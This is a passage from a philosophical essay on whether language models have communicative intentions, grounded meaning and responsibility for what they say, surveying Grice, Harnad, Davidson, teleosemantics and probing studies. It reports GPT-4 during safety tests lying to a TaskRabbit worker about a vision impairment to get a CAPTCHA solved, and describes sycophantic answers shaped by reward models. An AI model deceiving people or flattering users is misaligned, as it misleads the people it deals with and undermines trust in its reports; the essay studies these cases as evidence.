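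- **Commitment.** The friend has settled on getting this across, and chooses the next words to suit.
- **Adjustment.** When the first remark fails, the friend finds another way to the same end.

Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, explains the openness of communicative intentions with a variation on Grice's handkerchief example. Someone who looks the detective in the eye and theatrically throws Merel's handkerchief down at the murder scene, instead of secretly leaving it there, communicates that Merel is the murderer.

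The idea of commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. As Stone and Stojnić summarise it, an agent who forms an intention generally considers only the options compatible with it from then on, even if this means missing a better one. For example, the friend doesn't stop mid-sentence to consider whether a remark about lunch would be better received.

### The argument from training

The way developers train chatbots makes Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Developers commonly build a reward model, a second network that scores texts by how much human raters would like them, and adjust the chatbot so that its texts score highly.

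A reward model scores particular texts in particular dialogues. A speaker who wants to convey a proposition prefers texts that convey it, but nothing guarantees that a reward model scores texts on that basis. It might simply give higher scores to texts with certain words. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks, "Which is right: P or Q? I think it's P." A sycophantic chatbot answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It says "Yes" in both cases because raters like the word, even though the user never said Q was right.

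Stone and Stojnić also distinguish optimisation from commitment. Training teaches the chatbot to make choices that come close to the highest possible reward, but it is not clear that this commits it to any particular outcome. Finally, the scores reflect the combined preferences of past raters rather than the attitudes of the current user, so an output can score well even if the user does not understand or believe it. Grice also requires that the user be affected through recognising the intention, and Stone and Stojnić ask what that could amount to as a constraint on a reward model.

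These are good reasons to think that developers did not deliberately build communicative intentions into chatbots, but they are weaker evidence about what the training produced. Bonard points out that a network trained to complete text might develop the intermediate goal of working out what the writer meant, because that could be the easiest way to complete the text. He doesn't claim that this has happened, only that one can't rule it out by looking at the algorithm. Similarly, a system trained only for reward might learn to commit to its plans if constantly reconsidering them led to worse results.

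The point about raters is the least convincing of the three. A waiter may learn from past customers' tips, but he learns to find out what his current customer wants.

### What happens between the question and the answer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye look at how models process text. They require only an implicit intention, which a speaker has if her thoughts explain her words. Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers which train to take and where to get off, and these beliefs explain her answer.

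Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing similar happens in a model. It has stored only how likely various sequences of tokens are, and software picks each token partly at random. Sita chooses among ways of saying the same thing, but a model's options include meaningless fragments of words, and different picks can lead to answers that contradict each other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that any implicit intentions models may have are intentions to predict tokens.

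They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the input vector, which later layers change to fit the context. They also argue that because the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, it has no way of knowing that its data are language. But the flexibility of the architecture doesn't settle what a network learns from trillions of words.

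There is also direct evidence that models sometimes represent words well before they produce them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features are patterns of activity in the model that respond to particular things, and those for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but no longer rhymed.

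The random choice of tokens therefore doesn't prevent a model from working towards a later word. An internal state explains the words that lead up to the rhyme, which is roughly the structure that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. But the plan is only about a word, and someone who has decided to end a line with "rabbit" does not yet intend anybody to believe anything. The plan also lasts for only a single line of verse.

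### Unstable and indeterminate intentions

Millière and Buckner (2024) set a higher standard in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They say that communicative intentions are relatively determinate and stable, fit rationally with the agent's other intentions and beliefs, and are often hierarchical. For example, a philosophy professor giving a lecture intends to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of intending to teach the students something.

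Models seem to do badly by this standard. A model prompted to respond as a bird scientist will tend to give correct information about birds, but the same model prompted to respond as a conspiracy theorist might say that birds are robots. Even repeating the same prompt can produce different responses.

This shows that a model may have no single set of intentions that lasts from one conversation to the next, but not that it has none within a conversation. A barrister may argue for the prosecution one month and the defence the next, and still intend each jury to believe something definite. But the barrister has beliefs of her own whichever side she argues, and it is less clear that the model does. Perhaps any intention belongs to the character the model is playing.

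Millière and Buckner also worry about indeterminacy. Suppose a model writes about a chief executive's retirement and ends, "She left the company in a strong position." This could mean that the company was in a strong position or that the executive was. If the model has no stable intention to convey one of these, there is no fact about which it meant. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't help much, because it could make up an answer. Researchers would need to find out whether something in the model favoured one reading before it wrote the sentence, as they did for the rhyme.

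They do describe one case that looks more like a communicative intention. During safety tests, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

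A lie can involve a full communicative intention. The liar hides that the claim is false but openly wants the hearer to believe it. GPT-4's reply fits this description, and it was adapted to an unexpected question. Millière and Buckner are cautious because people supplied the goal of solving the CAPTCHA, and because this is a single anecdote about a system that outsiders could not examine. The origin of the goal seems less important than the lack of controlled tests, since an employee who lies on the employer's instructions still intends to deceive.

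### Whether people meet the standard

Another response is that the Gricean standard is unrealistic for people too. Young children talk before they can think about whether others recognize their intentions, and adults choose most of their words automatically. On this view, if one drops these requirements and compares how people and models work, there is no good reason to deny that models have communicative intentions.

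The comparison weakens arguments that hold models to Grice's full definition, but the lack of a good reason to deny that models have intentions is not a reason to think that they have them. The two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie still meets much of Grice's standard. If she gets a cup instead, she will protest and point again. She has a goal that involves her caregiver, sticks to it, and changes what she does when an attempt fails, and a model would have to do something comparable.

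### From plain observations to a full set of mental states

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think there is plenty of positive evidence, and that anyone can see it. Ask a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and it understands the question and answers it. They argue from observations like this to the conclusion that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. The part of the argument that concerns intentions goes as follows:

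1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, and speech acts are actions.
3. Anything that performs actions has intentions, which determine what the actions are for and how it carries them out.
4. Therefore ChatGPT has intentions.

Similar steps lead from correct answers to knowledge, from knowledge to belief, and from intentions to goals and reasoning. Cappelen and Dever treat answering questions as strong evidence of having a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. They compare it to finding Jones over a corpse with a knife in his hand, which is strong evidence that he is the murderer. Jones could be innocent, but that mere possibility is no reason to doubt his guilt. They say the same about imaginary systems such as the Chinese room, which show at most that the evidence could mislead.

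Cappelen and Dever defend the first premise by arguing that people are excellent at detecting minds, with a success rate they put well above 99%. People rarely mistake a refrigerator for something that thinks. A possible exception is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s from simple tricks such as turning a user's statements into questions. Bonard recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. Cappelen and Dever reply that ELIZA fooled people only briefly, if at all, and that people have had far longer conversations with current models.

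People's past success at recognising minds is not very reassuring here. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so fluent conversation was a very reliable sign of a mind. Developers have now trained systems to produce fluent conversation directly, and being able to tell people from objects such as refrigerators doesn't show how well anyone can judge these systems. Cappelen and Dever recognise that people might be detecting something that merely accompanies having a mind. They reply that readers attribute mental states to fictional creatures with very unusual bodies. But those readers know that the author has given the creatures minds.

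The first two premises are also hard to accept together. In one sense, a system answers a question if it reliably produces a correct reply. Anyone can observe this, but a search engine can do it without performing a speech act. If "answer" means something that only an agent can do, the second premise is more plausible, but a sceptic doubts that ChatGPT answers questions in this sense. Cappelen and Dever would reply that treating the model differently from a person without a reason is special pleading.

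They therefore ask sceptics to name a feature, argue that nothing without it could have mental states, and show that models lack it. They discuss eight candidates, including a body, the concept of truth and the capacity for pleasure, and reject them all.

For intentions in particular, commitment is a better candidate than most of these. Stone and Stojnić give a reason to think that intentions require it, but their case is weakest where they infer from how developers train chatbots that chatbots lack it. They are right, however, that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be, and without some explanation it is hard to know what to look for inside the model.

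### Recognising an intention and having one

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) looked inside models for a representation of the user's intention. In the experiment, users share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. Both kinds of message end with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the preceding sentence differs. One user says they are proud of the thing, and the other asks the model to be blunt.

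Kwon used 60 objects and eight ways of expressing each of two intentions. Kwon trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, to identify the intention from the model's internal activity just before it replied. The training used seven of the phrasings, and the test used the eighth. The probe was right essentially every time in all six models, from four families. A classifier given only the words of the messages scored 48%, about the same as guessing.

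The probe also worked when the user only implied what they wanted. A user might say that the object was a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or that it was going in their portfolio. In these cases, the probe scored between 87% and 95%, compared with 65% for the classifier that used only words.

Some of the models often ignored what the user wanted. Kwon measured how often they left out unrequested feedback when users wanted recognition. Kwon then steered the models by adding to their internal activity a pattern linked to the wish for recognition.

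| Model | Held back feedback by default | Held back feedback after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The steering was not selective in the two smaller Qwen models, where it also removed most of the feedback for users who had asked for criticism. Kwon also tested the contrast between users who wanted support and users who wanted help with a problem. The probe distinguished these two groups with 71% to 86% accuracy, but steering worked no better than adding random patterns.

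The study is good evidence that models encode what the present user wants, even if their training rewarded them for pleasing other people. But it does not show that they have communicative intentions. A shop assistant can recognise that a customer wants to be left alone without caring either way, and three of the models frequently kept offering unwanted advice. To find a model's own intention, researchers would need to look for a state that represents the belief the user is meant to form. They could then change that state and see whether the model chose different words to produce the new belief.

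### Long autonomous runs

Agents in 2026 can work on a single task for hours, and they could not finish many of these tasks without sticking to earlier decisions. Millière and Buckner's 2024 claim that models lack the capacity for long-term planning and goal pursuit is therefore out of date.

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to Madrid. It books a flight that arrives on the 9th, then looks only at hotels with a room for that night. If the airline cancels the flight, the agent finds another and changes the hotel. Bratman described this pattern, in which a decision rules out some options, raises further problems to solve, and stays in place until there is a reason to reconsider it.

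The agent's commitment may depend on records outside the trained network. It may keep to the 9th because the booking is in the text it is processing, or because the surrounding software maintains a list of tasks. This does not rule out an intention, since a person who would forget a trip without a diary can still intend to go. The dependence matters more if the question is whether the network alone has intentions. If an agent followed any plan someone slipped into its notes, however badly it fitted the task, its apparent commitment would come mostly from the notes.

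Stone and Stojnić think that adding tools and step-by-step reasoning makes communicative intentions harder to attribute, because it makes the basis of the system's choices less transparent. They also point out that the same reward model still determines the system's preferences. However, Bratman's condition concerns what a decision does after an agent makes it, not where the agent's preferences came from. Agents that reliably carry out long tasks plausibly meet this condition, at least if the model and its notes count as a single system.

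That gives them something like intentions to complete tasks, but an intention to communicate is more specific. An agent might find a cheap ticket and tell the user that it is non-refundable before asking for permission to buy it. If the user replies, "Great, I can always cancel," an agent that wanted only permission would buy the ticket, while one that intended the user to understand would see that the user had misunderstood and explain again before buying it. If agents did this reliably, in situations unlike those in their training and even when it made the task harder to finish, it would be much better evidence of a communicative intention than the length of the run.

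## Whether understanding needs a shared perceptual situation

Two people are tidying a kitchen. One holds out a saucepan, nods towards a hook above the cooker and says, "That goes back there." The other hangs the pan on the hook. A neighbour who hears the remark through the wall understands every word, and can work out that some object belongs in a place where it was before. But the neighbour doesn't know which object or which place, so can't tell whether the remark is true or how to act on it.

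A language model that receives only the typed sentence is in the neighbour's position or, according to some philosophers and computer scientists, a much worse one. The neighbour has seen and used saucepans, but a model trained only on text has never perceived anything. On this view, the model understands "saucepan" no better than it understands "that".

A hearer may need to perceive a scene to follow a particular utterance. Separately, a learner may need to perceive things of a certain kind to acquire the concept of that kind. The neighbour has the concept but can't follow the utterance. Conversely, someone blind from birth has never seen red but can follow "Pass me the red one" if they know that the red pan is the one with the loose handle.

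To follow an utterance, a listener needs information about the scene, which usually comes from perception but can also come from a description. Over the phone, the speaker could add, "I'm holding the small saucepan and looking at the hook above the cooker." A text-only model can use the same description, and it doesn't need one if the scene itself consists of text, like the drawing of a tower and a star discussed earlier. It is harder to say whether a system that has never perceived anything could have concepts at all.

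### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of symbols and finds more strings, looks those up, and eventually comes back to the start without having learned a single meaning. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. His argument has four steps:

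1. A definition explains a word only to someone who already understands the words in the definition.
2. The dictionary defines every word by means of other words in the dictionary.
3. So someone who understands none of the words can't learn any of them from the dictionary alone.
4. So at least some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions.

Few words would need a source of meaning other than definitions. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) treats a dictionary as a network in which each word points to the words it helps define. About 10% of the words are enough to define one another and all the rest. There are also sets about half that size whose words, once known, would let a reader learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions.

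Harnad thought the other source was the senses. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) describes it as "almost certainly" the sensorimotor capacity to pick out what the words refer to. This is a plausible account of how people learn, but the four steps show only that something besides definitions is needed, not that it must be the senses.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

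The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things after similar messages. A takes this as a sincere compliment. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't invent a use for the sticks. Bender and Koller say that the deception would fail at this point.

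This story contains a prediction about performance and a claim about meaning, and the prediction has not held up for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. A 2026 model can also give sensible advice about bears and sticks. One reason is that the octopus learned from two people's chat, while the models' training text includes a lot about bears.

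The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the bear. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that A may never notice the switch, and many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing to it. The octopus also clearly couldn't tell which was the coconut if someone put a coconut and a stone in front of it. But people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms. The octopus's case is more extreme because it can't recognise anything its words stand for, and the question is whether this difference of degree deprives all its words of meaning.

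### Two creatures and a common cause

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that a thinker needs both contact with objects and another creature that responds to the same objects. In *Externalisms*, he starts from the fact that beliefs are true or false, and that with few exceptions this depends on matters independent of the believer. He then has to explain how a creature's states could come to be about such matters.

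Suppose someone believes there is a bird outside the window. Davidson holds that in basic cases like this, a belief is about whatever causes it. But the belief has many causes, including the bird, the light it reflects and the stimulation of the person's eyes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, his answer resembles the way surveyors fix the position of a hill by drawing a line to it from each of two known points. If a second person also responds to the bird, and each responds to the other's reactions, the lines cross at the bird because it is a cause they share, unlike the stimulation of one person's eyes.

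Davidson called this triangulation. In a passage quoted at the start of James's *Triangulating Triangulation*, he compares it to teaching a word by pointing, but says the learner is not simply grasping "a meaning already there". The interaction is what gives language its content. He also thought that a solitary creature could not distinguish responding correctly from merely seeming to itself to do so. A model trained only on text has never looked at a bird with anyone, so on Davidson's account it has no thoughts about birds.

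A second observer helps less than this suggests. When two people watch a bird, their beliefs also have other causes in common, such as the front half of the bird and the egg it hatched from. Something about the people's needs and abilities has to explain why their beliefs are about the whole bird, and it could presumably do so for a solitary creature too. A solitary creature can also find out that it was wrong, for instance by biting into a wax apple. Davidson accepted that, on his view, animals without language have no beliefs. This is awkward, because a dog that barks up a tree after a cat has run up it seems to believe that the cat is there.

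Triangulation is more convincing as an account of how a language starts than as a requirement for everyone who later uses it. People learn to talk about quarks without looking at one with a teacher. Davidson could reply that they first triangulated on things like birds and apples, and that a text-only model has never done so.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, but do not show, that reference is the key to meaning. One of their examples is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or print stamps larger than a house for huge parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones instead of paper. People can recognise all of these as stamps without having thought of them before. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "postage stamp" can't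 come from the stamps people have encountered. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

This is a version of conceptual-role semantics, which holds that a concept's content comes from its place in a network of inferences and associations with other concepts. It deals well with concepts that have no instances. The phrase "aphid-sized accordion" is meaningful although nobody has seen one, and so is "perpetual motion machine", although nobody could build one. If a concept's role determines its content, then a model that connects "stamp" in the right ways with "letter", "payment" and "delivery" already has an important part of the concept.

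Piantadosi and Hill think that models can learn these connections from text because human thought produced the text, much as physicists could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. As evidence, they cite the finding that models trained only on text recover key parts of the geometry of colour space, in which orange, for instance, lies between red and yellow. After a few examples that pair colour words with colour values, large models can align their arrangement of colours with the real one.

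One objection concerns holism, the view that a concept's content depends on all its connections. If that is right, any difference in belief is a difference in meaning, and no two people ever mean the same thing by "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill accept part of this. They say the meaning of "postage stamp" changed when credit cards changed what counts as payment. They also describe the discovery that water is H₂O as enriching a meaning that was already there. A natural and fair reply is that communication requires only similar roles, but this leaves open how similar a model's network must be to a person's, and in which respects, for both to have the concept of a stamp.

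A more serious objection is that roles alone don't settle what would make a sentence true. Suppose someone has a table of the distances between fifty Spanish cities, with numbered labels in place of the names. They could reconstruct the map's layout from it. But the same table, at another scale, would fit fifty holes drilled in a board. The table is about Spain only if something connects at least some of the labels to cities. If three of them are assigned to Madrid, Seville and Bilbao, the positions of all the others follow.

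Piantadosi and Hill answer that reference is one optional aspect of a word's full conceptual role, and that it matters for some concepts but not others. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of conceptual role as relations between internal states, because a relation between a word and a city is not internal. Still, the map and the study of colour words both suggest that a good network of relations greatly reduces how much contact with the world a learner needs. The dictionary research also suggests this, since a small set of words is enough to define all the rest. None of this shows that a learner could do without any contact.

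### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth show how much someone can learn about a perceptible property without perceiving it. Locke thought they could pick up isolated facts about colour but would not understand it.

In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults who were blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially about everything except colour, yet colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering remarks such as "elephants are grey", they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour. Kim and colleagues concluded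 that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

Kim, Bedny and two colleagues later studied knowledge of colour itself in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups reasoned in the same way about why things have the colours they do. They judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they made similar inferences about objects the researchers had invented. This is nearly the opposite of what Locke thought, since the blind participants were weaker on isolated facts about colour but explained colours as well as the sighted participants did.

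These studies are strong evidence that a person can understand a good deal about colour without seeing it, but much weaker evidence about a system with no senses at all. The blind participants could touch and taste bananas, and they knew from experience what it is for a thing to have a surface or to differ perceptibly from another. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, connected the word "water" with what she felt when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. A defender of Harnad can say that language builds on what the other senses provide.

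A language model can easily reproduce the fact that bananas are yellow, because that fact appears many times in its training text. The model does best on such facts, which are the ones blind participants were least sure of. Its success with them is therefore poor evidence that it understands colour as those participants do. A better test would be to ask why two stop signs are likely to be the same colour but two cars are not.

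### What kind of grounding matters

A language model's internal states are vectors. Related words have nearby vectors, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols in a dictionary, but it's still unclear what makes them about anything beyond one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem in a paper first circulated in 2023 and published in a journal in February 2026. They think people often talk past one another about grounding because the word has at least five meanings.

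| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Saucepan" and saucepans |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and representations from the senses or of movement | "Saucepan" and how a saucepan looks or feels to lift |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Saucepan" and "lid", "cook" and "hob" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word and another's | Two people settling that "the pan" is the small one |
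| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Saucepan" and an entry in a shop's database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding mostly connect one representation with another, which leaves open how the second representation comes to be about anything. If "saucepan" gets its meaning from a mental image of a saucepan, for example, something must still make the image an image of saucepans. They allow an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

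According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the 2026 version also counts direct contact between a system's sensors and the world as sensorimotor grounding. The regress does not apply to such contact. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead argue that people think about many things they have never been in contact with. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it.

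Harnad's followers can answer that people learn about uranium through words such as "metal" and "heavy", some of which they learned through the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that models differ substantially from living things in depending entirely on other people's reports. They need to explain how such a system can have states that are about the world.

### How training could tie a state to the world

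Their answer comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind on which a state's content depends on its function. Two conditions have to hold:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. The state has the function of carrying that information, because a process of selection favoured it for doing so.

The second condition is needed because every effect carries some information about its cause. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire and can't be mistaken about it. A function makes mistakes possible. A heart that doesn't pump blood is defective, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping it. Similarly, natural selection favoured certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. When an optical illusion makes these neurons fire where there is no edge,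 they misrepresent the scene.

Models meet the first condition indirectly. The world affected people, people wrote text, and developers trained models on the text. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which human judges rate the answers. Suppose a model has two internal states that could influence its answer about the capital of Australia. One responds to how often a city's name appears near "Australia", and favours Sydney. The other responds to which city is the seat of government, and favours Canberra. If the judges reward true answers, training strengthens the influence of the second state. That state then has the function of tracking capitals, because tracking them made the answers true. The model can still make mistakes, just as the neurons can.

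They argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. People can describe the same situation in very many ways, so representing the situation can be more efficient for a network than memorising the descriptions. The best evidence comes from small models that were trained on records of board games and developed internal states that track the positions of the pieces.

This account makes history essential. Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and happened to create an exact replica of him, and he denied that this Swampman would have thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. The two models would give the same answers, but the untrained model's states would be about nothing, at least until someone trained it further. Anyone who thinks understanding consists in abilities,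 or in internal organisation alone, will find this hard to accept.

Grindrod, who argues that models are consumers of names, thinks it would be odd for a fairly marginal procedure at the end of training to decide whether a model has intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they aren't trying to explain why models are impressive. Many simple animals have states that are about things, and an impressive system might have none. They are right about that, but some of the oddness remains. If a model could name Spain's capital before anyone rated its answers, it seems natural to think it was already using a state that tracked capitals. Their argument about text prediction would remove the oddness, but they are confident of it only in limited domains.

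*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) raises a deeper problem, because it accepts the teleosemantic framework. Judges reward answers that they believe to be true. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would strengthen whatever state led the model to say so. On this view, text prediction gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and later training redirects those states towards human beliefs, but neither process makes them about the world.

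The objection's strength depends on how developers train the model. It is strong when judges rely on their own opinions, weaker when they look up the answer, and weaker still when no opinion is involved, as when a model gets a reward only if the program it writes runs correctly. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system may be able to understand without having states directed at the world, which would make the failure less important.

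Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves point out that the neurons that detect edges do not understand edges. Havlík asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding removes one obstacle to understanding, since a system whose states were about nothing could hardly understand Madrid or saucepans. But this kind of grounding may be common on its own, since a thermostat's designers also chose its metal strip because it carries information about temperature.

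### Different words, different needs

Rhee proposes that people refer to things through referential profiles, and objects to the picture of a word "hooking onto" an object. A profile is a structured set of ways to identify a thing, distinguish it from others, draw conclusions about it and correct mistakes. One speaker's profile for "Paris" may include a childhood trip and the smell of the metro, while another's may come entirely from books. They can still talk about the same city because their profiles overlap enough for each to correct the other.

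Rhee denies that models have human profiles, since they have no memories or perceptions to build them from. But text preserves how people have used, contrasted and corrected words, and training turns these patterns into relations between numbers. A model can therefore distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and connect the Louvre only with the one in France. Rhee calls this a derivative form of reference and says it doesn't amount to human understanding.

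If profiles have different ingredients, then both grounding and the damage from lacking perception should vary with the type of word. For "and", inferences may be enough. Most people learn "uranium" through testimony, and "postage stamp" depends largely on the role of stamps in a practice, so a model trained on text may lose little with either. With "red", it misses something that sighted people have, although the studies of blind people suggest that it misses less than one might expect. "Saucepan" probably lies somewhere between "stamp" and "red", because a saucepan has a clear purpose but also a shape and a weight. Anyone can learn from a grammar book how "that" works, but a hearer cannot learn in advance which object a speaker will mean by it on a particular occasion.

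This makes the general question of whether understanding needs perception seem badly posed. Harnad's argument still challenges the whole vocabulary, because it concerns how any word first gets its meaning. But it doesn't imply that every word a model uses is equally empty of meaning.

### Models that see and robots that act

Many current models process images, and some control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the grounding problem. A model can do without them if training on text can give its states the right function. Adding a camera is not enough, because it only supplies more numbers, which must have a suitable history just as the numbers that encode words must.

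They illustrate this with systems of increasing involvement in the world:

- **CLIP** learned to match pictures with their captions. The match was the only standard of success, so it is doubtful that its states acquired the function of tracking anything beyond pictures and captions.
- **SayCan** used a language model to break an instruction into steps, which a separate controller carried out with a robot's body. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the body added nothing to what the model's states were about.
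- **RT-2** started from a model trained on text and images, and its developers then trained it to turn what the camera showed and what people asked for into movements. Its states could gain new functions, because training favoured those that helped the robot to do what people asked.

In a 2026 post about the paper, they say the most interesting systems are now of this last kind, and mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Training for these robots links perception, action and success, and it favours some internal states because they help bring about a certain result in the world. It also partly avoids the objection about human beliefs, because if a robot is supposed to hang a pan on a hook and misses, the pan falls regardless of what anyone believes.

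Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on CLIP depends on their requirement about history. By Bender and Koller's standard, a model that processes images overcomes a real limitation, because it can pick out a coconut and their octopus could not. Anyone who thinks that understanding "coconut" partly consists in this ability should say that such a model understands the word better than a text-only model does, even if both had the same kind of training.

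Sight makes the clearest difference to understanding what people say. Suppose someone points a phone at the kitchen, holds up a saucepan and asks a model where it goes. The model no longer needs a description of the pan. If it suggests the cupboard and the person answers, "No, that goes back there," both are responding to the same pan and to each other's responses, which is at least the outline of Davidson's triangle. However, the model's weights usually stay fixed during the conversation. The model can use the exchange to identify which pan the person means, but the exchange comes too late to give it the concept of a pan, unless developers later use the conversation for training.

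Sharing a scene also requires each party to keep track of what the other can see. Two people in a kitchen do this all the time. One will wait until the other looks up before nodding at the hook. When a model sees the kitchen through a phone, the camera may show the pan and the hook but not the nod that connects them, and the person may forget that the model can't see where they are looking. A robot that could keep track as people do would notice that its owner had pointed while its camera was turned away, and would ask which hook they meant.

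## Whether understanding needs responsibility for what is said

Some philosophers think that a speaker who can't answer for her words doesn't understand what they mean. Suppose a woman tells a friend that the last train to Toledo leaves at nine, and he reaches the station at half past eight to find that it left at eight. He can ask why she said so, and she owes him an explanation and perhaps an apology. If a chatbot had given him the wrong time, he could correct it and it might apologise, but many people would doubt that it owed him anything.

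### Commitments and entitlements

On a widely held view, to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth, and other people can then ask the speaker to justify the claim. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that this commitment is owed to particular people. If a man misses his train because of what a friend told him, she owes him an explanation, but a stranger on the platform has no standing to demand one. Similarly, someone who promises to mow a neighbour's lawn owes this only to the neighbour. A drunk driver, by contrast, has to answer to the whole community.

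The American philosopher Robert Brandom based a theory of meaning on commitments of this kind. In Fenoglio's summary (*Asymmetric Communication*, 2026), speakers attribute two statuses to one another: a commitment, which a speaker takes on by making a claim, and an entitlement, which is her right to make it. When the friend names the time of the last train, she also commits herself to there being no train at ten. She is entitled to her claim if she has just read the timetable, but loses that entitlement if someone points out that the timetable is last year's. Listeners keep track of these statuses throughout the conversation, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

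Brandom goes beyond a theory of assertion and claims that grasping a concept consists in mastering such commitments and entitlements. In *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, Sambrotta (2023) explains that, on this view, understanding a word means knowing what follows from applying it, what counts as evidence for applying it and what it rules out. This is a kind of conceptual-role theory, but the role depends on which inferences people ought to draw, not on which they tend to draw. For example, many gamblers infer from a run of reds that black is due, but the meaning of "red" doesn't support that inference.

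Sambrotta uses this to deny that present computers understand language. They can draw correct inferences, but a system may behave in accordance with a rule without following it. Storing a copy of the rule inside the system wouldn't help, because something would have to determine how to apply the copy, and a further rule for that would raise the same problem. For Sambrotta, a system follows a rule only if a community treats its moves as right or wrong and holds it responsible for them. Sambrotta thinks people can't yet do this with machines, because machines can't suffer or enjoy anything and so can't appreciate punishment or reward.

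That last step is doubtful on Sambrotta's own terms. Sambrotta says people praise and blame one another to regulate behaviour, and that a responsible system must be able to learn from its mistakes. Training already does this to a language model by making it less likely to repeat the kinds of answer that raters mark down. If blame matters because it corrects people, pain is only one way to correct them.

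The philosopher John Haugeland thought that what machines lack is concern. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) quotes his remark that "computers don't give a damn". One defense of the claim begins with a man who expects a train at nine but finds the station dark at half past eight. He is bothered, and tries to find out which of his beliefs was mistaken. Something that did not care whether it was right would have no reason to give up any of its beliefs, so it would be odd to call them beliefs about trains.

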